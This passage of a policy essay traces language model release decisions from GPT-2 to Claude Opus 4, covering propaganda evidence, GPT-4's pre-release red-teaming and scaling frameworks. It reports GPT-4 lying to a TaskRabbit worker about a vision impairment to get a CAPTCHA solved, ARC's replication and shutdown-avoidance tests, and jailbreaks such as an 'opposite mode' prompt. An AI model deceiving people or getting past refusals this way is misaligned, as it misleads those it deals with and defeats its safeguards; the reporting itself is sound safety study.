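Critics also object that hosting concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that published weights give each person the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. A government can regulate a hosted model by making rules for one company, but if the weights are published, it has to look for misuse everywhere. This is a good argument for regulated hosting, but in 2020 OpenAI wrote the rules itself, and one of its employees told Shevlane that small companies shouldn't be making such decisions.

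### Two tests of misuse

Middlebury's extremism researchers, who had fine-tuned GPT-2 on manifestos in 2019, got access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic programme. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) report that they only had to write a prompt for GPT-3, whereas fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken 10 to 12 hours on a rented machine and produced a model that always sounded like a manifesto.

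In one test, the researchers asked GPT-3 about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory built on anonymous posts by someone who claimed to have secret government information. GPT-3 at first answered neutrally, writing that there was no evidence the posts' author was a military intelligence official. When the researchers put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the same questions, GPT-3 wrote that the author was a government insider, and its other answers mostly followed the theory too. They also had it imitate conversations between several users on a neo-Nazi forum and write antisemitic comments in Russian from English instructions.

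The researchers published output from the first or second attempt at each prompt to avoid picking only the best results. But they didn't count successes and failures over a large set of prompts or show the text to any readers. The study therefore established that extremist text had become much easier to make and came in more forms, but not that it would radicalise anyone. The researchers thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong, and worried most about a copy of GPT-3 that had none.

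The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, came closer to measuring persuasion. For CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), researchers tried GPT-3 on six jobs that disinformation campaigns need done:

| Job | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
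| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to suit another view | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Convincing style, unknown effect on followers |
| Wedging | Messages aimed at particular groups, for example by race or religion | Credible within minutes with human help, but full of stereotypes |
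| Persuasion | Messages to change people's views on foreign policy | Some readers changed their position |

For the last job, people chose the best of GPT-3's messages about sanctions on China and withdrawing from Afghanistan. The 1,171 Americans surveyed found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, according to IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*. After respondents saw five short messages against sanctions on China, the share who opposed the sanctions doubled.

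The surveys on GPT-2 had measured whether readers found an article credible. This survey found that machine-written text could change what people said they thought about a policy. However, a doubling can start from a small share, and a change of mind in a survey may not last. People may also have weaker views about sanctions on China than about which party to vote for.

CSET's researchers considered their results a low estimate of what a well-funded adversary could do, but they didn't expect GPT-3 to replace the people in a disinformation operation. It worked best with a skilled person writing the prompts and choosing among the results. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their judgement that no existing system could replace all of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran the 2016 campaign aimed at American voters. Because GPT-3's writing blended in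 so well, the researchers advised platforms to target fake accounts instead of trying to identify its text.

Both teams had OpenAI's permission to use GPT-3, so their results show what it could do for a propagandist, but not whether a propagandist could have gained access to it.

### EleutherAI publishes its own

The volunteers of EleutherAI wanted a model like GPT-3 that anyone could download. Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, was one of the group's founders. EleutherAI released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in the summer of 2021 and a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022.

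EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* makes three arguments for publishing. First, some safety research, especially on what happens inside a model, requires the weights. GPT-3 had existed for some time without causing a catastrophe, so it was better to study models of its size before more dangerous ones arrived. Second, EleutherAI thought that over 99% of the damage was done once GPT-3's paper showed that simply enlarging a known design worked, because rich organisations could then do the same. Third, withholding models would not make society less vulnerable to manipulation. To EleutherAI, selling API access and calling it safety looked like "security theatre" while cheap human troll farms carried on.

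Leahy still worried about AI. He told Shevlane that publicising what scale could do was potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. But once OpenAI had done it, he thought researchers urgently needed to understand such models. Even so, EleutherAI would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

The second argument depends on who does the harm. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors cause more than 99% of the damage, and that nobody can keep the technology from them. It offered no evidence for the figure. If both assumptions are right, OpenAI's controls prevented little harm and GPT-J made little difference. But if ordinary spammers and cranks cause much of the harm, GPT-J mattered more, because it gave them an unfiltered model that nobody monitored. The absence of a catastrophe is some reassurance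 about the risk of one, but it doesn't show whether GPT-J increased spam.

GPT-J weakened the restriction but didn't end it, since GPT-3 was 29 times larger. Shevlane found no open model that matched GPT-3 as late as February 2022, about two years after OpenAI had trained it. This gave OpenAI a head start of at least 20 months from the publication of the GPT-3 paper, compared with about six months for GPT-2. GPT-3's size protected it more than secrecy did. Leahy told Shevlane that copying GPT-2 had been a matter of plugging parts together, whereas a model of GPT-3's size had to run across many machines and was too much for one person to build. Even if a model of that size had been published, running it would have required equipment costing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

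OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, so anyone in a supported country could sign up and start at once. People who wanted to misuse the model no longer needed to write a convincing application or find a PhD student willing to help. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards made the change possible, including the content filter and models that followed instructions more closely. Developers still needed approval to launch an app, and the rules banned political campaigning, deception and malware. OpenAI also banned adult content, because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material.

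### The misuse OpenAI met

In March 2022, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, with its code-writing model Codex, for malware. Some other misuses, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, were more common than it had expected.

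OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. When it tried lifting the cap for a few customers, it found that length had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger.

OpenAI gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases and could count only those it caught. It wrote that misuse took many forms other than influence operations, but didn't write that influence operations were rare. A careful propagandist whose posts looked like ordinary opinion would have been hard to spot, as Porr was. Firmer evidence about propaganda campaigns dates from 2023 onwards.

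OpenAI admitted that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less thoroughly than it could have, because it had thought of the model as an internal research project. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on misuse that its policies didn't clearly cover.

### Caution or commerce?

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse and was now selling a stronger model. Microsoft soon obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 and built it into its own products.

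Preventing misuse and making money are both reasons for a company to keep a model's weights, so OpenAI's decision to host GPT-3 doesn't show which motive mattered more. Quotas are also ambiguous, since they limit spam and stop rivals from copying the model. The rules that turned customers away are better evidence. OpenAI kept people waiting for well over a year and refused political and adult uses that someone would have paid for. Bakz Awan, who made videos about GPT-3, argued in *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) that the company had "intentionally stunted growth". I would count this only moderately in OpenAI's favour, because a scandal would have been bad for business too.

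OpenAI replied that safety and profit often coincide. For example, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow users' intentions, began as safety research, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it. OpenAI conceded that the two can also conflict, as when automated copywriting suits paying customers but fills the internet with poor text.

### Research by permission

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later told the US Senate that withholding GPT-3 had stifled research into its abilities, limits and biases. At first OpenAI admitted very few academics, out of tens of thousands of applicants. Those who got in had quotas, and one told Shevlane of a student who had to ration her experiments until the monthly quota reset. Researchers couldn't inspect the weights, change individual parts of the model or compare versions from different points in its training. They couldn't see the training data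 either, which made it hard to tell whether GPT-3 had worked something out or copied it.

Outside researchers could still do many kinds of study through the API, and they used it to measure GPT-3's mathematical ability, truthfulness and bias against Muslims. More than 15 universities had access within months of the launch, compared with four research partners for GPT-2, because OpenAI no longer had to trust each one with a copy of the model. An OpenAI employee added that researchers who study the internal workings of models could still learn plenty from small ones. This is a weaker reply to EleutherAI, because it wanted to study abilities that appear only in large models.

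Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer a tool for analysing the model, and the developer would run it and return the results. This would let researchers study the model more deeply without having the weights, but they would still need the company's cooperation to examine its product. Once the waiting list ended, they depended less on the company for simple tests.

OpenAI also had information that no outsider could collect about what people were using GPT-3 for. Shevlane thought it should publish the share of use that went to each kind of application, so that social scientists could study real effects instead of guessing at them. By March 2022 OpenAI was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents.

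## Machine-written propaganda: the 2019 forecast compared with later evidence

OpenAI restricted GPT-2 and GPT-3 largely because it expected people to misuse them for propaganda, and much of Koplin's argument depends on the same expectation. The forecast combines four claims, any of which could be true without the next:

1. Language models make propaganda cheaper to produce.
2. The text they write persuades people.
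3. Propagandists will use them widely.
4. This will do measurable damage to public debate.

Evidence up to late 2026 supports the first claim. It also supports the second, although the effect on people's opinions mostly fades. Propagandists in several countries use language models, but nobody knows how much of their output the models write. Nobody has shown the fourth claim to be true.

### Cheaper production

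*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest look at costs. It studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 the site copied articles almost word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, replacing their names with its own. On 20 September it began publishing the same kind of stories in new wording. One of them ended with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

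Wack and colleagues compared DC Weekly's output before and after it began using the model, drawing on 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. With the model, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Their baseline was the busier part of the earlier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the gain. They couldn't rule out that the operators had also hired people or changed something else at the same time.

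This is an odd test of the forecast because the site had been copying and pasting articles, which costs almost nothing, so it had few writers' wages to save. The model mainly gave it wording that a search engine couldn't trace, and control over the slant. Previously the operators had to copy from outlets that already shared their politics. Now they could take a story from Fox News, or from Russian state media in translation, and have the model make it more cynical about NATO or kinder to Donald Trump. They also had the model score possible stories for importance, and they accidentally left some of these scores and instructions in the published articles.

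The site's range of topics also seems to have widened. Its longer list of sources is better evidence of this than a measure of topic diversity, which rose from 0.29 to 0.45. That measure averages how many topics each article mixes, so it is weak evidence of variety across the site.

Russia's Internet Research Agency needed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months. The comparison is rough because DC Weekly's staff numbers are unknown and rewriting someone else's news is easier than running hundreds of fake accounts. Still, few people familiar with the business seem to doubt that costs have fallen. An investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios in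 *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that lower entry costs were allowing many more companies to sell influence campaigns.

### Does the text change minds?

The Cornell surveys on GPT-2 and the ratings of Grover's articles measured only whether readers trusted the text. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's propaganda changed readers' opinions, and compared it with the work of real propagandists.

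They chose six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian. One claimed, for example, that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For each article, the team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three versions. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults how far they agreed with the main points, with or without having read an article on the subject:

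| What people had read on the subject | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Any of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles per subject, from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the propagandists' with almost no human help, and slightly more persuasive with some. The second result overstates GPT-3's performance, because the team used the survey results to pick the best articles. A propagandist would have to test the articles on readers first or be good at judging them.

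The original propaganda was also a fairly weak standard for comparison, since it contained typing errors and only 38.7% of readers thought it trustworthy. On this evidence, GPT-3 offered little extra persuasive power to someone who already wrote good English but much more to someone who didn't, and it saved labour for both.

Since then, researchers have concentrated on conversation, which hardly featured in the 2019 forecast. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each model tried to persuade people to adopt a set position on a political issue. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking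 to GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Supplying information did more. Models moved opinion by 10.6 points when told to stress facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

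One result is relevant to the release of weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, initially moved opinion by about 6 points. The team then had it write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect to about 9 points, as much as an earlier version of GPT-4o achieved without this selection step. However, a propagandist couldn't copy this with only a laptop, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations.

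People had still not lost to a model in a fair contest against skilled opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, arranged one, with 18,978 text conversations and cash prizes for the most persuasive people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. The researchers measured changes in opinion against those of people who had chatted about something non-political:

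| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved only slightly. Making the AI as slow and brief as a person did remove its lead. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

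Claude Opus 4.6 also increased charitable donations more than the canvassers did. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

But most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were also paid volunteers who had typed back and forth with the persuader for a median of 14 minutes, much more attention than most people give a stranger's political message.

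The second claim was right about articles but understated how persuasive conversation would be. Because that persuasion fades, a campaign that wants to change an election result would have to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them.

### Who has used it, and who noticed

Much of the public record of AI-assisted propaganda comes from OpenAI, which bans the accounts it catches and publishes reports on them. It rates each campaign on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which measures in six steps how far an influence operation has spread. A campaign at step 1 has stayed on one platform. At step 2 it is on several platforms, with little sign that real people have passed it on. At step 3 there are some signs that it has reached a real audience.

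OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, covered five operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia. None rated above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Two years later the range was much wider:

| Reported in 2026 | Campaign | Main use of ChatGPT | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Chinese posts against US tariffs and technology policy | Short comments and cartoons | Little or none for most posts | 1 |
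| August | A supposed research institute, promoted from Russia | Posts advertising its articles | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| October | Seven invented journalists, run from Iran | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| October | Russian operation in Latin America | Reports to superiors; some fake documents and audio scripts | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response | 5 |

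CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the two October campaigns were the first OpenAI rated as high-impact. They resemble what the forecast predicted, but the details make it less clear that they confirm it.

In Bolivia, the Russian operators circulated a fake recording of a water company employee who said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it. In Peru, by their own account, they posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as a war criminal. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one event took place. After a Polish report on it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

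ChatGPT contributed less to this than the rating suggests. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used it to write reports to their bosses, in which they sometimes took credit for other people's work. AI-made fakes were a minority of what they did. They also ran a fake research centre whose local employees wrote most of its material, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. OpenAI said that both October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (quoted in Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

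The Iranian campaign supports the forecast better. Its operators needed fluent articles that real editors would accept, and one outlet that published them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. The operators also mass-produced comments for social media, but hardly anyone reacted to them.

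Campaigns repeatedly did best when they got stories into outlets that already had readers, and worst when they relied on fake accounts. DC Weekly's most successful story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted. The machine-written articles around them were probably there to make the site look like a real newspaper.

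Astroturfing, Koplin's second threat, has also appeared. The Diplomat (2025) describes Chinese operatives who used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to overthrow China's ruling party. They then used it to write an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash.

Follower counts can be misleading because followers may be fake or inherited from an account's previous owner. One account in a campaign that OpenAI rated at the low end of step 2 had 17,000 followers. It was created in 2014, used for three days and then inactive until mid-2024, which suggests that the operators had taken over an existing account.

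OpenAI can't see what people do with open-weight models, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. OpenAI's list may therefore include only careless operators. OpenAI also has a stake in some of these cases, because the June report covers campaigns that criticised data centres and OpenAI itself.

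A company that hosts a model can detect propagandists who use it. In early 2025, OpenAI caught a Chinese operation placing anti-American articles, translated into Spanish, on Latin American news sites. Its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, told Axios that his team could not have connected the articles with the operation's posts on X if the operation had not used OpenAI's models (*OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*, 2025).

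The third claim is true in the sense that state-linked groups and commercial firms in several countries have taken up language models. They use them for translation, planning and paperwork as well as for writing propaganda. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study in Taiwan and India that is separate from the similarly titled one on DC Weekly, found that Indian creators, who wanted to persuade people and didn't need to deceive them, often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce legal risk.

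### Damage to public debate

The Breakout Scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether anyone changed their vote or stopped trusting the news. No study has tied machine-written propaganda to a measurable change in voting or trust in the news across a whole population.

The lack of observed damage from machine-written propaganda is weak evidence that none occurred, because such damage is extremely hard to detect. Russia's 2016 campaign reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, and researchers still disagree about what it achieved. Most of the campaigns OpenAI has exposed were far smaller.

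A rough calculation shows why such an effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a campaign draws 100,000 people into long conversations with a chatbot, in a country with 10 million voters. If the chatbot's effect falls to 1.9 points after some months, as it did in the 2026 experiment, average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.019 points. An ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of about three points, which is far too large to detect this change. The effect could still matter if the 100,000 people all lived in a few closely divided districts.

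The calculation also shows why reach may matter more than persuasiveness. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would double the total effect, but so would finding twice as many people willing to talk to it, and campaigns differ far more in their reach than in how persuasive each message is. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about their own results. A campaign can use a language model to write a million messages cheaply, but it still has to get people to read them.

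Individual falsehoods have done some harm. Residents of La Paz heard that they might lose their water, and Peruvian schoolchildren took part in an event that foreign agents had apparently set up. These harms are much smaller than the one forecast in 2019, that large volumes of false text would make it hard for citizens to know what to believe. Nobody has shown that language models had done this by late 2026, but the evidence is too limited to rule it out.

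### Spam, fraud and careless text

Koplin and OpenAI also warned about more ordinary misuse, which has received less attention. Fraud fits the forecast well because a swindler needs only a few replies and doesn't need victims to stay convinced for months. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described scammers who used ChatGPT to sound more engaging and less foreign. One network practised "pig butchering", in which the fraudster befriends a victim before proposing a fake investment. It looked for American men in their forties with medical jobs and replied to their posts about golf.

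MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes another group, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate its messages and invent people to send them. As with propaganda, these groups mostly sped up work they already did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the same about this network. OpenAI also claims that people use ChatGPT to identify scams more often than scammers use it to run them. That may be right, but only OpenAI has the chat records to check it, and a count of chats doesn't show how much money people lost or avoided losing.

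Careless publishing has happened much as Koplin described. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of mostly nonexistent books, because a freelance writer had compiled it with AI and hadn't checked the result. Nobody meant any harm. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite finds that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, but that shows only how much text is machine-written, and some of it may be more accurate than what people would have written themselves.

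### What the quiet of 2019 can show

OpenAI found no large-scale misuse of GPT-2 in 2019. Critics could conclude that the model had never been dangerous, and supporters that the caution had worked. The finding does little to decide between these explanations, because we would expect it under either one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer starts out thinking GPT-2 was equally likely to be harmless or dangerous but well contained. Suppose also that the chance of a quiet year is 95% if it was harmless and 80% if it was dangerous but contained. After a quiet year, the observer should raise the probability that it was harmless only slightly, from 50% to about 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)).

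Events after the restriction ended are more informative. If the delay had held back propagandists, they should have started using GPT-2 once the full version was released in November 2019, since defenders were still not ready. Yet DC Weekly, the best-studied case, adopted a language model only in September 2023, and by the site's own account it was the much stronger GPT-3. This suggests that GPT-2 was not much use to propagandists, but doesn't prove it, because in 2020 nobody was watching for machine-written propaganda as closely as OpenAI now watches its own servers.

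Propagandists' own records would be better evidence. OpenAI's recent reports rely partly on internal memos that operators had ChatGPT write for them. If a 2019 memo showed that a troll farm had tried the smaller GPT-2 models and given up because the writing was poor, that would count against the need for caution. The memo would support caution if the group had instead complained that it couldn't get the largest version.

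Researchers could also follow campaigns after a ban. A Russian-linked operation that OpenAI reported on in October 2024 later came back with a news brand called Newstop Africa. By August 2025 the brand's main X account had 172 followers, and its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. The operators used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video generators. Bans help if they reduce banned groups' output, but do little to limit the harm if the groups generally carry on at the same volume with other models. Outsiders could measure output from public posts without OpenAI's data.

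To learn what language models add to propaganda, researchers would need a comparison group, which the DC Weekly study lacked. They could compare several propaganda sites that adopted a model at different times with sites that hadn't yet adopted one. Finding enough sites would be hard, because most operators don't leave the model's notes in their articles.

Given what is known now, delaying GPT-2's release probably prevented very little propaganda. OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019, when no one had run experiments on persuasion with such models and there was no record of how propagandists would use them.

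## GPT-4 and the reviews that now come before release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages while still collecting evidence about misuse, and learned about the misuse of GPT-3 largely from its customers. It did much more of the testing for GPT-4 before release. It finished training the model in August 2022, had outside specialists try to make early versions do harm, retrained the model in response and launched it on 14 March 2023. Since then, leading developers have written down what they will do if tests find a dangerous ability, and some governments have made parts of such reviews compulsory.

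### What the testers found

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a published report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests, describes the review. More than 50 outside experts from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare red-teamed the model, which means they tried to make it do harm so that OpenAI could find its faults before release. OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, had the experts probe them, added safeguards and tested again.

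Some of this work used an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards. This was sensible because it showed what people might get out of GPT-4 if they got past its refusals.

| Area | What GPT-4 could do | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Find scattered public information faster than a search engine | Long instructions were often vague or wrong; it designed no new biochemical substances |
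| Hacking | Explain some flaws in short programs; write realistic phishing emails when given facts about the target | Poor at writing code to exploit the flaws |
| Propaganda | Rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor | Invented facts, which mattered where reliability did |
| Privacy | Connect details such as an email address and a phone number | Needed outside data to help identify private individuals |
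| Acting alone | Carry out some steps, such as getting help from a hired worker | Could not copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown |

The weapons test was a simple measure of marginal risk. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI thought this would mostly help people without scientific training. Those people would still need materials and a laboratory, so the hours saved would be a small part of the work. OpenAI did not ask the testers how likely anyone was to try to make a weapon.

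One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the scientific literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar chemicals for sale, and the same method might find substitutes for a dangerous compound. When the tester ordered one of the chemicals, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the parcel came to the tester's home anyway. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or made a mistake. The supplier's address requirement, a check outside the model like those Koplin's web of prevention relies on, therefore worked only in part.

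The test that attracted the most attention came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC put GPT-4 into a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then set it tasks that a model might have to do to survive on its own. In one task, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

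ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication. But ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not test the final version, which OpenAI says was better in some of the areas that had limited earlier versions. The finding therefore applied to a somewhat weaker model than the one OpenAI released.

OpenAI also conceded that its choice of experts had skewed the review. The experts were often highly educated or from the industry, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Such a group is likely to look for dangers that universities and AI companies already discuss.

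### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI filtered some sexual text out of the training data but relied mainly on fine-tuning. People ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained the model to give answers like those they preferred. The model was still too cautious about some harmless requests and willing to meet some harmful ones, so OpenAI added GPT-4 itself as a second grader. It used a written set of rules to classify each answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or harmful content. Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. To teach it the difference, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible.

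The finished GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the previous model. On a standard test, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures compare two different models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the review.

Determined users could still get past the refusals. One method was to tell GPT-4 to give each answer twice, the second time in an "opposite mode". Another was to use the instructions a developer can set before a conversation begins, for instance to tell the model to take on the views of a misogynist. OpenAI called its safeguards brittle and backed them up with monitoring, which it could do only because it hosted the model. It could then warn, suspend or ban people who kept asking for forbidden content.

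OpenAI ran its own adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. It had tested similar versions earlier, but four days would have left little time to fix a serious new fault.

### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI also worried about "acceleration risk", meaning that a striking new model might make rivals hurry and that companies in a race might neglect safety. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on the review. It also recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how the timing of the launch, the publicity and the way it sold GPT-4 would affect measurable signs of a race.

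The forecasters predicted that either waiting another six months or launching GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would slow the race. OpenAI didn't wait, and gave paying ChatGPT subscribers access to GPT-4 on the day it announced the model. Microsoft disclosed that its new Bing search engine, unveiled in February, was already running on GPT-4, so some of the public had been using a version of it before OpenAI published the results of its review.

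OpenAI's answer on publicity was that quiet launches had done little good when ordinary people could try a new ability for themselves. ChatGPT, which it had launched in November 2022 as a "research preview", is one example. GPT-3 is another, as the model still made the news even though its paper was deliberately dull.

Nobody can check the forecast, since nobody knows what rivals would have done if OpenAI had waited. OpenAI published no figures with it and called the method experimental. But the advice exposes a gap in the head-start rule, which treats the date of a rival's release as fixed. If a heavily publicized launch makes rivals work faster, the first developer's decision partly determines that date. Another six months' delay would also have cost OpenAI sales, while most of the benefit of a slower race would have gone to other people.

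### Writing the rule down first

OpenAI had no published rule for how to act on the GPT-4 findings. For example, it had not decided in advance how many hours saved on weapons research would be too many. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models, published such a rule, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Both in effect require the company to have certain safeguards if tests find a certain ability.

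OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development too.

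OpenAI's main safety framework listed persuasion as a risk in 2023, but OpenAI dropped it from the second version and left it to its usage rules. The framework then had no threshold for the danger that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2. Persuasion returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for it. That document's headings closely follow the EU's code for AI developers, which suggests that regulators had some influence on which risks OpenAI lists.

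Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds by who would gain from the model. The first applies if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon, with potentially catastrophic results. The next, for new weapons, applies if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

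Another threshold concerns research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a comparable cost, or if AI has probably doubled the speed of progress. In the policy's example, AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the speed would produce two years' progress in one, or a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement.

### Claude Opus 4

A threshold is easy to apply when a model is far below it. Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic couldn't show to be far below the threshold.

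At the time, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All its earlier models had been at ASL-2 or below. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood that month, a model could stay at ASL-2 only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Otherwise Anthropic had to put the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model didn't need even stricter ones. Serious doubt was therefore enough to trigger the stricter level, even without proof that a model was dangerous.

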